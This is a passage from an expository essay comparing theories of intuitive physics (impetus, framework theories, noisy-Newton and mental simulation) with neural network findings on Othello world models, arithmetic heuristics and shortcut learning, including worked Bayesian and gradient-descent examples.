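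That last step does not follow, as Michael Ranney, who had run similar experiments, argued in the same journal. Ranney (1994) points out in *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics* that people in the second experiment were about twice as likely to get the path wrong when they gave an impetus explanation as when they didn't. Ranney also objected that Cooke and Breedin had put different ideas into one category. People who think the ball curves after leaving the tube expect it to keep its earlier motion, while those who think it drops straight down from the cliff expect it to lose that motion. Nobody will look consistent if the category mixes such different ideas. Also, two of the three cliff drawings that the experimenters counted as correct showed the ball falling vertically at the end of its path, which is a common mistake.

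The test was also hard to pass. Nearly half of the written explanations in both experiments were too vague or incomplete to reveal any belief, even after the experimenters asked for more detail. When McCloskey interviewed 13 people at length, he found an impetus theory in 11 of them. A long interview may bring out beliefs that people don't bother to write down, or it may give people time to make up a theory, as Kempton's Bill seems to have done when questioned about thermostats. We can't determine which explanation is right by comparing the two methods.

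Ranney agreed that people's answers depend heavily on the wording and the situation, but thought those answers could still rest on fairly stable and systematic ideas. This seems the fairest reading of the two experiments. They are strong evidence against the idea that most untrained people apply one impetus theory to every problem, but they provide much less evidence about whether people have several smaller beliefs, each stable in its own area.

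### What a framework theory would keep

The psychologist Stella Vosniadou has tried to explain the variety without giving up coherence, by proposing that children have a framework theory, a small set of background assumptions that they rarely state. In this account, children answer a question by building a specific model that fits those assumptions. Vosniadou developed the idea from children's beliefs about the shape of the earth. A child who assumes that the ground is flat, and then hears from adults that the earth is round, may conclude that it is shaped like a pancake, while another child may find a different compromise. The models vary and are fairly easy to change, but only a few fit the framework, which changes slowly.

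Vosniadou and Christos Ioannides later applied this to what children mean by "force". If a child assumes that rest is natural and that motion always needs a cause, then the upward push on the coin, the fading impetus and the marker that moves in the direction of its last kick are all consistent with that assumption. The child could therefore give different answers to different problems while reasoning from the same assumption.

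This compromise is attractive, but it is harder to test than the impetus theory because a framework that permits more answers is harder to contradict. It should count against the framework if a person breaks the assumption by saying on one problem that a moving object needs nothing to keep it going and on the next that it does. Cooke and Breedin found people who mixed Newtonian and impetus explanations in this way, though many of them had studied physics and may have been half-way between two frameworks.

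diSessa and colleagues (2004) tried to settle the matter by copying the methods of the coherence side as closely as they could, and did not find the consistency that Ioannides and Vosniadou had reported. Nor is it clear that there is one answer for everybody. When Clark and colleagues (2014) reviewed earlier work in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, they noted that the results had differed between every city and country studied. They then compared students in two Turkish cities and found no difference, either in how consistent the students were or in what they meant by force, although students of different ages and university subjects did differ. Language, schooling and the researchers' own methods all remain possible reasons for the earlier disagreements.

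diSessa admits that the two sides are closer than their slogans, since no one thinks that children are completely unsystematic. The dispute is about how much system there is, and researchers have rarely said how they would measure it.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Researchers who study neural networks have had much the same argument, with the advantage that they can look inside a network and switch parts of it off. Some held that networks trained to predict text only memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations, while others suspected that they build a model of whatever produces the text.

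Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs over. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's only input was a list of the squares played in each game, such as E3 or D6, with no indication that these names stood for places on a grid.

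After training, the model's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on the full range of games.

To test whether the transformer represented the board, they then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the transformer's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white at a given point in a game. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent when given the activity of an untrained transformer, so the probe alone does not explain the low error rate.

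A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal activity until the probe's reading of one disc switched to the other colour. They then let the network continue, and its predictions shifted toward the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

People understandably took this for a world model, because the network learned only from lists of moves, yet it kept track of the board and used the board to choose moves. The experiment nearly meets the definition of a world model quoted at the start, which three of the researchers later wrote. Its main weakness was that linear probes, the simplest kind, did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely fixed this by probing for whose disc was on a square instead of what colour it was.

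But a network can represent the board without working it out the way a person would. A person updates the board with a single rule, looking along each line from the new disc and flipping what it traps. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the same transformer, found many separate rules, each dealing with a small part of the board. Such a rule might amount to "if someone has just played on this square, and these two neighbours are occupied, then that one has probably flipped". The investigators could not rule out that the network also had a compact general procedure, but their best guess was that it had only the separate rules.

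So the probe results are compatible with the bag of rules, because the network represents the board and uses the rules to compute it. The rules may not be a defect either. One reader replied to the report that a bag of rules could be close to the best that this architecture allows. The network passes each move through eight layers and then has to produce an output, so it can't keep stepping along a line for as long as it needs to. It would have trouble running a person's rule, even though that rule is much shorter to write down.

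Later work has not settled the argument. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports that early layers of an Othello network detect patterns on the board while deeper layers follow the moves, a finding either side could accept. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues for a world model, because such networks learn the rules of the game and do not merely memorise patterns. That contrast omits a collection of local rules, which is neither a memorised list nor a general understanding of the game but could still produce nearly perfect play.

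### How to get 158 without subtracting

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bag of heuristics in language models doing arithmetic. It studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, as they completed sums such as "226 − 68 =". A few components copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where the model produces the answer. From about half-way through the network, individual neurons then make some answers more likely than others. Only about 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5 per cent, are needed to get sums right.

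Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the problem, and none of them subtracts. One responds strongly to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. A simplified example, with some invented rules, shows how such neurons can together produce the right answer. Suppose that, alongside the real neuron for 150 to 180, another responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, and raises the score of answers ending in 8. The highest scores then belong to 158, 168 and 178. If a third neuron raises the score of numbers from 140 to 165, 158 has the highest total and becomes the model's answer. Each neuron raises the score of the right answer only slightly, and raises the scores of many wrong answers by the same amount.

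To check that the rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons belonging to one type of rule. Accuracy on sums that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The remaining rules evidently made up for part of the loss. The researchers then chose which neurons to switch off for each sum separately, based only on which rules should apply to it. In the model whose training they could follow, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. That model had relied on such rules since it first did arithmetic well, so they were not left over from a stage before it learned a proper method.

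The researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and they acknowledge that they may have missed others. Llama3-8B also reads a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so it can't easily subtract column by column as children do. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn differently. All four models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. Small networks trained only on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) have learned a general method instead of a bag of heuristics. This counts against the claim in *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum essay, that a bag of heuristics is "all there is" in neural networks, unless the parts of a general method count as heuristics too.

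### Errors that follow the surface

Someone who has a wrong method makes predictable mistakes. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will say that 226 − 68 is 242, and will make the same mistake on every problem that requires borrowing. A model that uses a bag of rules should fail more erratically, because whether it gets a problem right should depend on the particular numbers, and it may fail on a problem that looks no harder than the ones it solves. Nikankin and colleagues found that no fewer rules applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but those rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total, partly because some neurons fail to respond to cases that fit their pattern.

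Knowledge in pieces likewise predicts that people's errors will change with features of a problem that don't affect the right answer. Much of the evidence supports this. In Cooke and Breedin's second experiment, people without much physics chose the right path 75 per cent of the time when picking from two drawings, but drew it correctly only 58 per cent of the time. Smith, Battaglia and Vul found in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* that people who badly draw the path of a ball falling from a pendulum can still place a bucket to catch it.

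But some surface changes hardly matter. Turning the tube on the page, or giving it a straight entrance, raised the average score in Cooke and Breedin's first experiment only from 3.7 to 3.9 out of 4. A ball and a stream of water also differ in more than appearance, so someone who believes in impetus could have reasons to treat them differently.

The cliff and the rocket are a better test. In both cases a body moves steadily in one direction while something accelerates it at right angles, so both paths are parabolas. Impetus theory also gives no obvious reason to expect different answers, since each body already has its own impetus when the new influence begins. Yet in the first experiment people got the path right for 72 per cent of the cliff problems and only 31 per cent of the rocket problems. We should expect this gap if people answer from pieces of experience, because nearly everyone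 has watched something roll off an edge but hardly anyone has watched a rocket turn in space.

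## The view that people reason with sound physics from uncertain inputs

People judge speeds and positions imprecisely by eye, and they can't see mass or friction. According to psychologists' "noisy Newton" account, the mind applies roughly correct laws of motion to these uncertain estimates, and people's errors come from the estimates.

People's errors are often lopsided, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. If noise alone caused the errors, overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out. But Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, showed that noise can produce lopsided errors when the observer also has a reasonable expectation about how fast things usually move.

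### Which block is heavier?

Proponents of this view set out to explain experiments in which two blocks slide along a line on a screen and collide, and people say which block is heavier. When a moving block hits a stationary one, people tend to think the moving block is heavier, often even when it is lighter. Earlier psychologists attributed this to two rules of thumb: a block that moves faster after the collision is lighter, and so is a block that bounces back.

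Newton's laws give the right answer from four velocities. Call the masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, the velocities before the collision *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the velocities afterwards *v*₁ and *v*₂, with motion to the right counting as positive. Block 1 starts on the left and runs into block 2. The number *e* measures how bouncy the collision is, from 0 if the blocks move off together to 1 if they lose no energy. The standard collision equations then imply

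*v*₁ + *v*₂ = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + (1 + *e*) · (*u*₁ − *u*₂) · (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/(*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Since *u*₁ − *u*₂ must be positive for the blocks to meet, the sum of their velocities goes up in the collision if block 1 is heavier, goes down if block 2 is heavier, and stays the same if their masses are equal. So an observer with perfect eyesight could tell which block is heavier just by comparing the sum before and after the collision.

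An observer with imperfect eyesight has to work with probabilities. Write *O* for the observed velocities and *S* for one possible state of affairs, meaning particular masses, a particular bounciness and particular true velocities. Bayes' rule gives the probability of that state after watching the collision:

*P*(*S* | *O*) = *P*(*O* | *S*) · *P*(*S*) / Σ *P*(*O* | *S*′) · *P*(*S*′)

The prior, *P*(*S*), is the probability the observer gave to *S* beforehand, and *P*(*O* | *S*) is the probability of getting those readings if *S* is true. The sum runs over all possible states. The prior incorporates Newton's laws by excluding any state whose final velocities don't follow from the masses, the bounciness and the initial velocities. To judge which block is heavier, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the states in which block 1 is heavier and compares the total with that for block 2.

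In one trial that Sanborn and colleagues discuss, the blocks have equal mass and *e* is 1. The observer's readings happen to be exactly right. Block 1 arrives at 3.18 centimetres per second and stops, and block 2 leaves at 3.18. Both sums are 3.18, so the masses appear equal from the readings alone.

But the observer also expects things to move slowly. In the model, each initial velocity has a prior centred on zero with a variance of 4, so their sum has a variance of 8. The final sum must be more spread out than that, because it equals the initial sum plus a term that depends on the unknown masses and bounciness. With the model's priors, its variance comes to about 14. The noise in the observer's reading of each sum has a variance of roughly 1.4 at these speeds. If we simplify by treating each sum separately and all the distributions as normal, the best estimate is the reading multiplied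 by

prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

This gives about 2.7 for the initial sum (3.18 × 8/9.4) and about 2.9 for the final sum (3.18 × 14/15.4). The observer concludes that the sum has gone up and therefore that block 1, the moving block, is heavier. If the stationary readings stay at zero, block 1 seems about 7 per cent heavier.

This error doesn't cancel out over many trials, because the prior always lowers the initial sum more than the final one. Correcting the readings this way is still reasonable, because it makes the estimates better on average in a world where slow movement is more common.

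The equation also suggests why the bias should be larger when the blocks bounce less. A given difference in mass changes the sum by an amount proportional to 1 + *e*, so when *e* is small, it takes a larger difference in mass to offset the same error in the sums. When Sanborn and colleagues repeated an older experiment with 22 people, the bias did grow in this way. At *e* = 0.5, the moving block seemed as heavy as the stationary one when it had only 59 per cent of the stationary block's mass. At *e* = 0.1 the figure was 27 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. In perfectly bouncy collisions (*e* = 1) it was 91 per cent, which is too close to equality to be sure there was any bias.

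The model fitted these judgements better than the two rules of thumb did. It also explains an earlier finding that the bias gets stronger when a screen hides the blocks until they collide. In the model, an observer who can't see the initial velocities relies more on the prior, which lowers the initial sum further. If people were simply drawn to the block that moved first, hiding its approach should have removed the bias.

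With the same settings for velocity, the model also accounts for a puzzling finding by the psychologist Albert Michotte. People are more likely to say that one block set another moving when the second leaves more slowly than the first arrived. This is consistent with physics, although Michotte thought it wasn't, because a faster departure is a bigger effect. If the masses are equal and the first block stops, the second can't leave faster than the first arrived, so a fast departure is evidence that something else moved it.

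### Towers and a physics engine in the head

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people handle complicated everyday scenes with something like a physics engine, the software that moves objects in video games. An engine starts with the shape, mass, position and velocity of every object, calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats the step. The mental version would run a few times from slightly different starting points, because the person isn't sure exactly where everything is.

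To test this, the researchers showed 13 people 60 pictures of towers, each made of ten blocks, and asked how likely each tower was to fall, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the same towers, the model moved each block at random by about a fifth of the length of its shorter side, added a random force about as strong as a light tap, and simulated the effect of gravity. Its prediction was the average proportion of blocks that fell, across many runs.

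The correlation between the model's answers and people's average ratings was 0.92. When the researchers removed the noise, so that the model always predicted correctly which towers would stand, the correlation dropped to 0.64. People were right about only 66 per cent of the towers, and the noise helps to explain their errors. One tower looked as if it must collapse but was delicately balanced. People rated it among the least stable, and so did the noisy model, because nearly any small shift in the blocks would bring it down.

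The same engine, with the same amount of positional noise, also predicted people's answers to other questions. When people predicted which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89 per cent of towers. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, the difference affected people's answers in about the same way as the model's. In the hardest task, people imagined someone bumping a table covered with red and yellow blocks, and judged which colour would mostly end up on the floor. The correlation between their judgments and the model's was still between 0.86 and 0.89. Rules based on visible features, such as the height of the tower, matched people's answers less well throughout, though a better set of features might have done better.

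People can also infer objects' masses from how the objects behave. *Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes* (2016) gives the example of a tower that ought to fall but stays up, which suggests that certain blocks are heavier. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, people watched pucks collide and then had to slide one into a target area by holding down a button. Heavier pucks required a longer press, and people used the masses they had inferred from the collisions to decide how long to hold the button. This would be hard to do with a rule that only identifies the heavier puck.

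*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* presents evidence that people have a mental resource specifically for physical reasoning. Such a resource would count against the idea that people solve each kind of problem with its own unrelated fragments, but it would not show that they run simulations. As the paper acknowledges, a set of rules could be just as general if it covered behaviour that occurs in many situations.

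### What an engine would cost

*Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) argues that simulation can explain only a small part of what people do. Much of its case is that working physics engines are hard to build. No existing program handles every kind of object and material. Experts have to choose a method for each job, and a few seconds of a realistic disaster in a film may take several days of work. Robots that work well in simulation often behave differently in the real world. Yet ordinary people know what will happen if they use a bread knife, a grater or a lawnmower on the wrong thing, and no engine covers all of these cases.

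A physics engine also needs a complete description of the scene, and it computes a whole trajectory even when the question doesn't require one. In one experiment, people predicted which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first. When obstacles made it impossible for the ball to reach one of the targets first, people answered much sooner than a simulation would have. Some researchers have therefore combined simulation with rules.

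Supporters reply that a mental engine could be much cruder than scientific software. Ullman et al. (2017) point out that game engines use "shortcuts and hacks", and suggest that the mind may have arrived at similar ones. The mental engine may also need only a few simulations. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from how much each person's ratings varied that people based a judgement on only three to seven simulations, and in the model so few gave nearly the same predictions as a large number.

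This is a good reply about towers, but it doesn't show that the theory extends to lawnmowers. Davis and colleagues also note that the tower experiments used an ordinary physics engine, without the crude approximations that the theory attributes to the mind. So we learn little from those experiments about how crude a mental engine could be and still match people's answers. The experiments do make it plausible that people simulate rigid objects over a second or two, but they are far from showing that people understand the physical world in general this way.

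### A judgement that no simulation should give

Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) raise a more pointed objection in *Broken Physics*. They showed 60 people short clips in which a pink sphere was falling toward a hole in the grass while a cannonball flew across the scene and might hit the sphere. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People estimated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. Later, without being told that the scene was the same, they estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

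The longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one, because every case that fits it also fits the shorter one. Yet people gave the longer description an average probability of 45 per cent, against 37 per cent for the shorter one, in which the sphere ends up on the grass. On average across the eight scenes, 72 per cent of the 60 people made this error. Further experiments used other scenes, and other wordings in case people had misread the question.

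Psychologists have known this "conjunction fallacy" for decades from questions about people's jobs and opinions, but it is especially hard for a simulation theory to explain. Suppose someone imagines the scene ten times and the sphere ends up on the grass in four of them. The runs in which the cannonball knocks it there are among those four, so there can be at most four of them. A person who ran a few new simulations for each question might get the order wrong by chance, but chance errors would not consistently favour the longer description across 60 people and eight scenes. Adding more noise to the positions or speeds doesn't explain the error either, because however noisy the simulations are, the runs that fit the longer description are still among those that fit the shorter one.

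Ilona Bass and colleagues have replied that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. The question about the grass mentions only the sphere, so some people may leave out the cannonball and imagine the sphere dropping into the hole. The longer question mentions the cannonball, so they include it. Suppose, for illustration, that the cannonball would knock the sphere onto the grass 40 per cent of the time and that the sphere would otherwise fall into the hole. If people leave out the cannonball half the time when the question doesn't mention it, their average answer will be 20 per cent to the shorter question and 40 per cent to the longer one. A model of this kind closely fitted people's judgements in a set of scenes that extended the original ones.

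This reply preserves the claim that people simulate, but it changes what "sound physics from uncertain inputs" means. A person who leaves out the cannonball has a model of the scene that is false in an important respect, not an uncertain estimate of where the cannonball is, though the laws they apply may be correct. Leaving out an object to save effort is harmless if the object would have missed anyway, but in this experiment the cannonball often would have hit. If the reply is right, the error should shrink when something draws people's attention to the cannonball before they answer the shorter question.

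### Could any result count against it?

A supporter of noisy Newton may seem able to explain any error people make. With a free choice of prior and noise, a Bayesian model can produce many different errors, and if that fails, the supporter can suppose that people leave something out. Vicovaro (2023), in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, says that modellers usually attribute people's departures from Newton to perceptual noise or to shortcuts that save computation. In *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, for example, people predicted the path of a ball that bounced behind a screen. To match their answers, the model needed an additional expectation about where balls tend to end up. Davis and colleagues object that nothing justified this expectation in advance.

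The choice is partly constrained, however. The collision model used one set of values for two experiments on mass and kept them for judgements of cause, adding three more. Sanborn and colleagues also tried 16 other settings, changing one value at a time, and the average bias toward the moving block remained in 94 per cent of them. In the tower studies, the researchers fitted the positional noise once and then kept it fixed. Researchers can also measure some of the quantities separately. The study of the bouncing ball measured people's perceptual noise directly, and *Velocity—Not Perceived as Such* found that people see heavier-looking objects as moving more slowly than lighter-looking ones at the same speed. A model that includes this illusion for one task should have to include it for the others.

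*Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects* reports an experiment in which people could not see one of the two blocks after the collision. The older rules of thumb require both final speeds, so they predict that people will have to guess. The noisy Newton model estimates the missing speed from the rest of the collision and correctly predicted that people would do better than chance.

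This view has much more trouble explaining other results. When two objects collide, they exert equal force on each other, but people say that the moving one exerts more. Mayrhofer and Waldmann, in *Towards a Pre-Newtonian Intuitive Physics of Object Collisions*, argue that Newton's laws can't yield this answer, and propose that people reason with an impetus-based physics instead. As with the cannonball, noise can't explain the error, because forces that are equal in every simulation are also equal on average. Sanborn and colleagues concede that judgements of force seem to be an exception, but suggest that people may not mean by "force" what physicists mean.

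That explanation doesn't work for falling objects. Vicovaro reviews experiments in which people watched life-sized simulations of wooden and polystyrene spheres falling about two metres. They accepted impossibly fast falls as natural for the wooden spheres and impossibly slow ones for the polystyrene. Mass affected their judgements even when the simulation included air resistance, which makes light objects fall a little more slowly. In another experiment, people saw two spheres rolling down ramps and steps and did worse than chance at predicting which would reach the ground first. Noise alone can only lower performance toward chance, so something else must have led people to choose the wrong sphere.

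Some specific noisy Newton models have failed. But the general idea that people reason correctly from some prior and some noise is much harder to refute, so a good fit is weak evidence for it unless the researchers fixed the model's settings beforehand.

Even a good fit with fixed settings doesn't show that people have anything like Newton's laws in their heads. Sanborn and colleagues replaced the equations in their model with memories of 50 imperfectly perceived collisions in which one block was far heavier than the other. The simulated observer judged a new collision by its resemblance to these, and gave nearly the same answers as the equations had, including the bias toward the moving block. Such an observer would be reliable only for events similar to those in memory, and would have little basis for judging a rocket turning in space. Sanborn and colleagues accept that people's Newtonian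 knowledge may be local, tied to what they see and hard to apply to a problem in another form. If so, the same person could judge collisions sensibly and still draw a curved path for the ball leaving the tube.

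## The view that learners take the easiest feature that predicts

An observer who judges collisions by their resemblance to remembered ones does well as long as new collisions are like the old ones. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued more broadly that many neural network failures that look unrelated, in systems that read X-rays, caption photographs or screen job applicants, have the same cause. The network relied on a feature that predicted the answers in its training examples and was easier to learn than the one its designers had in mind.

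They compare this with a story about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart. The story comes from a conversation with Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, not a published experiment, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. But it shows that a shortcut need not come from a failure to learn. Smell led to the reward as reliably as colour did, so nothing in the rats' experience favoured the rule the experimenters wanted.

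### Rules that pass the test

Geirhos and colleagues rank decision rules by reliability. The worst rules fail even on the training examples. Overfitted rules are better, shortcuts are better still, and the best is the rule that people intended, which keeps working when circumstances change. The researchers trained a standard network on pictures of stars and moons, intending it to classify them by shape. The network learned to use location instead, and when they moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing.

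Under this scheme, a rule is a shortcut if it fails where people intended it to work, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition. More seriously, the scheme doesn't predict which of the successful rules a network will learn. Saying that it will learn the easiest one predicts nothing unless we can tell which rule is easiest before we train the network.

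### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2 per cent) than in the NIH (1.2 per cent) or Indiana ones (1.0 per cent). Each network's score was the chance that it would rate a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

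Much of the higher score could come from recognising the hospital. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, the one with pneumonia will be from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH nearly three times in four. A rule that ignores the lungs and rates pneumonia as more likely in every Mount Sinai patient gets all of those pairs right, and scores 0.861 overall. Recognising the hospital is also easy. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify it was right about more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from the two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

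To test whether networks use the hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers built training sets in which the two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, differed only in how common pneumonia was. When it was equally common in both, the network scored 0.739 on the familiar hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. When 9.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1 per cent of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the network scored 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores could be off by almost 0.1. But the large rise at the familiar hospitals is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital.

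The original network probably learned something about the disease as well. Geirhos and colleagues write that it succeeded "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That seems too strong, because the network scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which is far better than guessing, and it had not been trained on any X-rays from there.

Testing at a new hospital exposed this shortcut, but it would not expose all of them. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a tube in the chest to treat it, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to detect the tube. Such a network could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease,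 and they also warn that tests on outside data may not expose such shortcuts.

Newer networks have related problems. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays of people who had none, then ran existing networks on the edited images. Adding one disease tended to raise the networks' predictions for others too, even in large models trained on many collections of X-rays. Sick patients often have several diseases, so one disease is a usable cue for another. Some of the increase may be justified, however, because radiologists found that the generator had often enlarged the heart when it was supposed to add something else.

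### When the core feature is perfect

In the X-ray data, knowing the hospital made the network more accurate on familiar cases, so any method designed for accuracy on such cases will tend to use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a version of this for a standard statistical model. It is harder to explain why a network would use a shortcut when a core feature already gives the right answer every time.

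Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that networks can rely entirely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict better. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the two classes using that feature alone. If the positive examples all have high values and the negative ones all have low values, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in seven bands, it takes six. In one experiment, a one-cut feature predicted the label 95 per cent of the time, and each of many seven-band features predicted it perfectly. The trained networks got about 95 per cent of new examples right. When the researchers scrambled the one-cut feature, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so the networks were not using the perfect features. The same kinds of network reached 100 per cent when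 trained on data without the one-cut feature.

They found the same preference with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a vehicle below, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four well-known types of image network relied entirely on the digit, and scrambling the vehicles made no difference. Animals sometimes do something similar, which psychologists call blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it may fail to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well.

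In the experiment with the 95 per cent feature, the networks got more than 98 per cent of their *training* examples right. The one-cut feature alone can't account for that, so the networks must have memorised many of the cases where it failed.

### What makes a feature easy

We can say in advance which feature is easier by counting cuts, but it is unclear how to count them for grass. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They varied the two separately, so their claim about easy features is not circular. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label 90 per cent of the time. The larger they made the circle, the more the network relied on it. When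 the circle was large enough, the network relied on it more than on the square, even if the circle's colour indicated the label less reliably.

A background such as grass is similarly available because it takes up so much of the picture. The researchers also trained networks to recognise birds photographed against land or water. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings.

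Neither shape's colour was a perfect guide, so an ideal statistician would have used both. Hermann and colleagues count as bias only the reliance beyond what that statistician would show. By this measure, deeper networks were more biased, while linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, had hardly any bias. The researchers also prove, with some approximations, that a network with one nonlinear layer is always biased toward the more available of two equally predictive features.

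### The first step of training

A small calculation shows how a feature's size can outweigh its reliability. Let each example have a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The core feature *c* always equals the label. The shortcut *s* is +5 or −5 and has the same sign as the label 95 per cent of the time. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results,

*f* = *w*_c · *c* + *w*_s · *s*

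and answers +1 if *f* is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training reduces the average of log(1 + e^(−*yf*)), known as log-loss or cross-entropy. This is large when *f* has the wrong sign, and shrinks toward zero as *f* grows in the right direction.

Both weights start at zero. In the first step, gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to half the average of *y* times the feature:

core: ½ × 1 = 0.5

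shortcut: ½ × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25

If the step size is η, the weights become 0.5η and 2.25η. On an ordinary example with label +1, the core feature adds 0.5η to the output and the shortcut adds 5 × 2.25η = 11.25η, which is 22.5 times as much. On an exception with label +1, the output is 0.5η − 11.25η = −10.75η. The model therefore gets the exceptional 5 per cent wrong, although the core feature predicts all of them correctly.

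Size counts twice here, because a larger feature makes its own weight grow faster and then gets multiplied by that weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a simplified network. Early in training, the network learns the spurious feature faster if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is how often the spurious one agrees with the label. In the example, the left side is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and the right side is 1.

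### What later training can repair

As training continues, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(*yf*)), so examples that the model already gets confidently right have little effect, while the exceptions keep pulling. The shortcut's weight stops growing when each exception pulls 19 times as hard as each ordinary example, because exceptions are 19 times rarer. Meanwhile, every example pulls the core weight upward. With a step size of 0.1, the shortcut's contribution to the output peaks at about 2.7 after roughly two dozen steps. The core feature's contribution overtakes it after about 240 steps, and from then on the model gets every example right.

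The shortcut still has some influence. Its contribution settles at about 1.5, while the core feature's keeps growing slowly. This does no harm while the shortcut keeps its usual size, but the model will misclassify a new example with a shortcut of size 50 and the wrong sign unless training has run for more than fifty million steps. If the shortcut had agreed with the label in every training example, its weight would have stayed at five times the core feature's throughout training, because there would have been no exceptions to hold it back.

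Real examples also contain many details unrelated to the label, and a model can use them to memorise the exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a similar task with 298 random numbers added to each example. Their shortcut had size 10 and agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but it got fewer than 40 per cent right in a test where the shortcut usually had the wrong sign. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help, and by the end the training loss was about a billionth, so there was almost no error left to correct.

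Many settings of the weights fit those 1,000 examples perfectly. Log-loss never quite reaches zero, so a model can always reduce it by making its outputs larger. In the long run, a linear model trained this way approaches one particular setting, the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gets every training example right by a margin of at least 1.

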